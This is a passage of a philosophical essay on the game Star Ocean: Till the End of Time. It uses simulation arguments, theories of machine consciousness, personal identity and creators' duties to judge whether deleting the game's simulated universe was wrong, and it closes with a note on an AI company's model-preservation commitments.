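Greene argues that one good use of ancestor simulations would be to rerun history with small changes, for example to find out what caused the First World War. This takes many runs, and each has to stay close to what could have happened in the original world. If the inhabitants discover that they are simulated and this changes their history, the run is no longer useful as data, and the simplest thing to do is to stop it.

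Greene compares the test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If nothing happens, you have learned very little, since a well-made simulation would also pass the test, and if something does happen, you may not survive it. Physicists would not run a particle collider experiment that had even a 0.001 per cent chance of destroying the Earth, and Greene thinks the same standard should apply here.

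On this view, arguing about simulations is safe because people in an unsimulated world would have the same arguments. But a simulated civilisation that runs its own simulations uses its makers' computing power, which gives the makers another reason to end it. The experiments that Neukart and colleagues propose would carry both risks, since they involve creating simulations that might create further simulations and observing what happens.

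The Time Gate's warning fits Greene's distinction between thinking about the makers and probing for them. It went to researchers who had investigated the gate, whereas no account of the game describes the Vendeeni provoking Luther by working out that they had makers.

Luther's motive is different, however. Greene's simulators stop a run because its results are worthless, and Greene allows that an entertainment simulation might cope better with its inhabitants' discovery that they are simulated. Luther does run an entertainment simulation, but his concern is security. The researchers came closer to what Bostrom calls trying to hack the simulation, which he compares to trying to set off a nuclear explosion by banging two rocks together. Such an attempt is foolish, and more so if it can work, as it could for Robert Leingod's team. But Greene's argument is advice for people whose makers are still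 undecided. Once Luther had refused the team's offer to stop, they could no longer protect anyone by being cautious, and engineering their children to fight back was a reasonable gamble, at least for the galaxy.

A discovery might not spoil a simulation. People would still have jobs, wars and a climate to worry about, and many already believe that somebody created the world. Life also goes on in the game's epilogue. The makers might even be hoping for a discovery, especially if they suspect that they are simulated themselves and want to see how a society reacts. In that case, refusing to run the test could disappoint them, so caution would count against both running it and refusing to.

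Greene makes an exception for simulations designed to study this discovery, but can reply that it is only one of many questions a historian might ask. Shutdown would also be so much worse than ignorance that even a small chance of it would matter. Some critics say that this is Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Greene answers that the loss here is finite, so we can weigh it by its probability in the ordinary way. That answer is sound in principle, but nobody knows the probabilities. The case for caution depends on more makers being willing to end a simulation after a discovery than for lack of one. This seems plausible for simulations run for historical research, but it is a guess for all others.

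*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) starts from what a person should expect to experience next and treats the external world as an approximate description that emerges from those expectations. The theory implies that switching off a simulation does not generally end its inhabitants, which is close to how the game ends. This would make shutdown less frightening, but the theory is highly speculative and not a good reason to be relaxed about switching off a simulation.

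### Whether simulated things are real

Part of ZombiePie's complaint about the twist is that events in somebody's online game don't matter. If the reason is that a simulated world isn't real, the philosopher David Chalmers disputes it in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), which he wrote for the official website of *The Matrix*. In the film, a programmer called Neo learns that his city is a simulation and that his body is lying in a pod. Chalmers rejects viewers' usual conclusion that almost everything Neo believed was false. He writes, in a line quoted in the blog post *Matrix Metaphysics* (2004), that "even if I am in a matrix, my world is perfectly real".

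Physicists found that tables consist of atoms and are mostly empty space, but nobody concluded that tables don't exist. If atoms turned out to consist of bits in a computer, we would likewise have learned something new about what tables are made of, and they would still hold up plates. As Greene explains Chalmers's view, a belief such as "I have hands" would remain true. We would only have to revise our beliefs about what underlies physics and where it came from.

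Chalmers developed the idea in *Reality+* (2022). One consequence, as Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* sums it up, is that life in a simulation is still perfectly meaningful. Bostrom also sees no benefit in saying that a simulated world isn't "really real". It would be one part of reality, along with the computer and the people who built it.

Fayt is a better example for Chalmers than Neo, because he has no body outside the Eternal Sphere and has lived there all his life. If Chalmers is right, the war on Elicoor II really happened, and so did the events of the earlier games. Their heroes were wrong about some things, such as what magic is and what the Time Gate was for, but they were right that people were in danger and that they saved them. Luther calls the inhabitants mere data, which may correctly describe what they are made of but doesn't show that they don't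 exist.

So the twist did not make the earlier stories unreal, and Gotanda presumably agrees. But Chalmers's argument doesn't answer the complaint that Sphere's staff may have rigged some of those stories, and that complaint is stronger if the disasters in them were real.

Critics can also dispute the step from tables to bits. In *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the same kind of virtual world to argue for a different possibility, that space depends on our minds. The distance between Earth and Elicoor II would then be part of how the inhabitants experience the program, and nothing in Sphere's machines would need to be that far apart. The planets might still be real in some sense, but the heroes would have been wrong about space as well as about what things are made of.

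Summers and Arvan (2021) give a more damaging reply in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*. They consider panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and a related view that matter has the qualities we find in experience without itself being conscious. They argue that if either is true, running the right program may not be enough to produce a mind, and the only way to live in a simulation may be as a real brain connected to one. That would undermine both Bostrom's assumption that computers can produce minds and Chalmers's reassurance. Neo could still be conscious, since he has a brain in a pod. Fayt is only data, so even if his planet is as real as Chalmers says, there might be nobody on it to experience anything.

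## Whether deleting simulated people would be wrong

Deleting the Eternal Sphere is mass killing if its inhabitants are sentient, but if they can't experience anything, it harms only the customers who enjoyed it and the staff who built it. Luther and his sister Blair disagree about which it is, and Luther never changes his mind. In the English script, as TV Tropes' *Party Members* quotes it, he dies shouting "Data! They're nothing but data! Why am I-I being deleted!?" He can be deleted presumably because by then he is data too, at least inside the tower.

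### The evidence in the story

According to TV Tropes, Luther claims that the inhabitants think and act for themselves only because Sphere programmed them to behave like people in 4D space, and that they have no right to be anything but their makers' playthings, however far they develop. The first claim is about sentience and could be true. The second is meant to hold even if the inhabitants are sentient, and Luther gives no reason for it except that he made them.

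Blair believes the simulated people have souls and a right to exist. She is a good witness because she works on the Milky Way and must know its inhabitants better than almost anyone else at Sphere. She also sticks to her view when it becomes dangerous. Luther sends two managers to kill her for helping the party, and later abducts her.

Blair's best evidence that the inhabitants have minds is that they do things nobody at Sphere seems to have planned. They work out that they have makers and then fight each other over how to respond. But such behaviour might prove little. When Luther abducts Blair, he replaces her with a program that imitates her. The heroes soon see through it because it smirks and talks in riddles. As they delete it, it laughs and refuses to tell Fayt where the real Blair is. So Luther can write a program that acts defiant even while it is being deleted. Either such defiance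 is poor evidence of a mind, which weakens Blair's case, or the program had a mind and the heroes killed it.

A better reason to distinguish Fayt from the false Blair is that people in the Eternal Sphere seem to have working bodies, and perhaps working brains as well. Robert Leingod's team gave the three children their powers by changing their genes, which would not have worked if the Sphere simulated only outward behaviour. If Fayt does have a working brain, he would be conscious on Bostrom's assumption about copied brains. The false Blair may be only an imitation, and so might not be conscious.

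### Whether a program can have a mind

Bostrom assumes that the right organisation is enough for a mind. Chalmers argued for this assumption in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to incoming signals exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour can't change, because every muscle still receives the same signals. After the last replacement you have a silicon brain, and you still say your toothache hurts.

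If you no longer feel anything, your experience must have disappeared during the operation. It might have disappeared all at once, but then a single chip made the difference between a full inner life and none. Or it might have faded gradually, so that for part of the operation you insisted that a faint ache was agony, even though your reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the pain would remain. If he is right, and if the Eternal Sphere reproduces the organisation of a brain, then Fayt feels pain for the same reason we do.

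John Searle gave the classic reply in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program also understands nothing, since it shuffles symbols by their shape. In his view, we have no more reason to expect a simulated mind to think than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. On this view, Luther is deleting a very detailed description of people rather than people who can think.

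The rainstorm example can't settle whether a simulated mind is a real one, because some simulated things do what the originals do. A simulated calculator really adds, and the question is whether a mind is more like a storm or a sum. The example also suits Luther poorly, because the party climbs through a computer monitor into his world and defeats his head of security. Searle would not take this as evidence of a mind, since he argued that giving the program a robot body would not make it understand anything either. Still, Luther can hardly claim that what happens in his machine has no effect outside it.

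In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that brains do not have software that can be separated from the hardware. Brains constantly predict and regulate the body's state to keep it alive, and Seth suspects that experience arises from this process, down to the chemistry of single cells. That would also undermine Chalmers's surgery, because some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, and a chip that did the same job would need a metabolism too. Seth does not claim to have proved that only living things can be conscious, but he thinks it likely enough that we should doubt that computers can be.

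Fayt eats, bleeds and ages, but if Seth is right, a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, so Fayt isn't conscious and never feels hungry. If his body is a living one when the party crosses into 4D space, he might become conscious for the first time on Flad's street, with nineteen years of memories of things he never felt. He would not notice anything odd. It would then be wrong to kill him there but harmless to delete him once he had gone home. This is consistent but hard to believe, and I suspect most players would take it as a reason to side with Blair.

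None of these arguments is strong enough to make anyone certain, which is a problem for Luther in particular because he wants to do something irreversible.

### Luther's case for self-defence

Luther has a better argument, which is that the inhabitants are dangerous whether or not they have minds. They can rewrite the code of their world and have found a way into his. According to TV Tropes, Fayt's power surrounds the party with a bubble in which the laws of the Eternal Sphere still apply, so their magic works in 4D space, where they would otherwise be ordinary humans. A few researchers secretly produced three children with such powers, so a whole civilisation might produce an army of them. The people of 4D space, who mostly spend their time playing games, would be in no condition to resist.

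That is a real danger, and people may kill in self-defence even when the attacker is sentient. But under the usual conditions, the force must be necessary, proportionate to the threat, and aimed at those who pose it.

Luther's first order was unnecessary. The researchers offered to give up their work, and he could at least have tested whether they meant it. He could also have tried to destroy the Time Gate. His best option was to pause the galaxy. Paused people can't attack anyone and would not notice the interruption, so Sphere could have taken as long as it liked to find a fix. He would not have lost customers either, since he had already closed the region to the public. He also condemned the galaxy before the researchers engineered their children, so much of the threat he could later point to was a response to his own.

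The order also punishes the wrong people. The Executioners wipe out the Aldians, who were at war with the Federation and had no part in its research on Styx. In a later crossover story that restages the confrontation, Luther calls his visitors "virus scum" and tells them to pay for their crimes. This is inconsistent, because a virus can't be blamed for what it does. And even if a few scientists were to blame, that wouldn't justify punishing their entire galaxy.

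Luther could answer that he isn't sure the inhabitants are sentient and is sure that his own people are. Suppose that 4D space has M people, who will all die with probability r unless he acts. The galaxy has N people, who are sentient with probability s. If he simply compares expected deaths, erasing the galaxy makes sense only when

rM > sN

The game gives no figures, but if 4D space has ten billion people, the galaxy has ten trillion and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, Luther would need to put the chance that the inhabitants are sentient below one in 10,000 to justify deleting the galaxy. A reader who finds Seth convincing might put it at a few per cent, but hardly that low. If the Eternal Sphere has a hundred billion galaxies like this one, the chance would have to be below one in a quadrillion to justify the second order.

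This is a crude way to think about killing, and many philosophers would reject it because it allows Luther to sacrifice any number of innocent people if the benefits outweigh the harm. It also ignores the pause. But this kind of reasoning is the most favourable to Luther, and it still counts against him. The numbers are so lopsided that he would have to be practically certain that Blair is wrong.

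The second order is even harder to call self-defence. By then the party is in his tower and he is losing, so he may well be entitled to fight them. But the other galaxies are no danger to him, and deleting them makes nobody in 4D space safer.

The heroes have a much stronger claim. They face an attack that has already killed billions, they go to the tower to negotiate, and they fight only Luther, who refuses to call it off. Killing him does not stop the deletion, but they could not have known that.

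### Whether a backup would make it better

Some people interpret the ending to mean that somebody restored the universe from a backup. If Luther had kept a backup, he might say that deleting the universe was no worse than putting its people to sleep.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard test for this. A machine on Earth scans you, destroys your body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The replica remembers your life and carries on with your plans, so you seem to have travelled. Parfit then imagines an improved scanner that leaves the original alive. You can talk to your replica on Mars, and if you learn that you are about to die, it may be little comfort that the replica will live. Parfit nevertheless concluded that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, character and intentions, and that being replaced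 by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

It is easier to accept that Fayt would survive being copied than that we would. Computers copy data all the time, within memory and between machines, and Sphere may have moved Fayt between machines many times before he left for Hyda IV. If copying kills him, he may have died repeatedly without anyone noticing. It seems more sensible to think that a simulated person survives copying, and that an exact copy, restored from the moment he was deleted, would still be Fayt.

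Real backups are rarely that recent. Restoring one from a year earlier would give most people a year of amnesia, but it would not bring back children born since then. It would also undo every friendship formed and every change of heart from that year. Deleting people while keeping a backup is killing them unless somebody later decides to restore it, and the victims have no say in that decision.

Restoring a backup made after most of the damage would not bring back the people the Executioners had killed. If older backups existed, the rescuer at the game's ending chose not to revive billions of people.

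Even a perfect backup would not excuse Luther's method. The Executioners bombard planets instead of quietly switching them off, so the inhabitants have time to be terrified.

### What makers owe their creations

Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) starts from the principle that two beings deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way. Being made of silicon, or having been designed, is not relevant in itself, so an artificial being with a mental and social life like ours would deserve the same consideration as a human stranger.

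They then argue that its makers would owe it more than that, because the makers of a sentient being are responsible for its existence, character and circumstances in a way that we usually aren't for a stranger's. Parents have a similar responsibility for their child. Luther's responsibility goes further than a parent's, because he also wrote the laws of nature that his creations live under.

Luther's second claim, that created beings are their makers' playthings, resembles an objection that Schwitzgebel and Garza consider. They imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs its owner ten dollars a month to maintain, money the owner would rather spend on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner tells it to be grateful for the years it has had, since it would never have existed otherwise. It would be monstrous for parents to say the same to a child, because giving someone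 a life does not entitle you to take it back.

A more serious objection is that Luther never meant to create anybody. He wrote routines for a game, and people appeared in it after billions of years of simulated history, whereas parents choose to have children, or at least know how it happens. I think this excuses Luther for not planning for the inhabitants' welfare at the start, but it doesn't excuse him once Blair has told him what she thinks they are, because people who become parents by accident still have duties to the child.

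How far the duties go is less clear. Sphere may not have to run a universe forever at any cost, since a company can go bankrupt. But we expect a parent who can't care for a child to find someone who can. Luther's sister wants to take over, and six other major cities might help.

Robert Leingod, the other maker in the story, is not blameless. He altered his son Fayt before the boy could consent, and he kept it secret for the rest of his life. TV Tropes says he knew that Fayt and Maria might never forgive him. But he did it to give them a chance to survive, and he dies pushing Fayt out of the way of a shot. Luther, by contrast, decides to erase his creations when they threaten his business.

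### Bergamini's reading

In *Star Ocean: Till the End of Time; a Nietzschian approach to games*, Andrea Bergamini (2018) reads the story through Friedrich Nietzsche, who attacked Plato and Christianity for ranking a "true" world above the one we live in. In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners take shadows for reality until one escapes into the daylight. *The Matrix* keeps this ranking, since waking from the simulation is progress. Bergamini argues that *Till the End of Time* overturns the ranking, and in the abstract cites the holographic game in the tutorial and how the heroes come to accept their condition as simulated beings.

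Much of the plot supports this. The party sees the higher world and goes home. The higher world is unattractive, and its people have so little to do that TV Tropes describes them as "bored as hell". The ending fits less well, because Fayt saves his universe by declaring it independent of 4D space, as if it would be worth less while it ran on somebody's machines.

Bergamini also treats the killing of Luther as emancipation, and finds a practical atheism in the game, which holds that we wouldn't have to bow to a creator even if one exists. Cliff, the former leader of Quark, accepts that the 4D beings are gods but won't worship them because they are jerks. Yet players kill gods in a great many Japanese role-playing games, including *Final Fantasy VI* and *Xenogears*, which Bergamini mentions. The final battle against the creator may therefore owe more to the genre than to Nietzsche, and Bergamini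 leaves open whether tri-Ace had Nietzsche in mind. The heroes are also right to fight Luther because they are defending themselves, even if his death isn't a liberation. Only Sophia, in one of the endings, stops to think about what killing the creators means.

Finally, Bergamini turns from Luther to us, taking the game as a warning against behaving like careless gods towards our own creations, AI in particular. Bergamini connects this to Bruno Latour's argument in the essay *Love Your Monsters* (2011) that we should care for our technologies as we do for our children. The whole reading comes from an extended conference abstract, which outlines an analysis but doesn't carry it out. For example, Bergamini promises to go through every appearance of religion in the game, but doesn't do so in the abstract.

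At least one AI company now takes a small precaution of this kind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, the learned numbers that define each model, for at least as long as the company exists. Of its several reasons, it called the possible effect of retirement on a model's own welfare the most speculative. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for every model. It has continued to retire models, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again, but for now most are stored and the public cannot run them.
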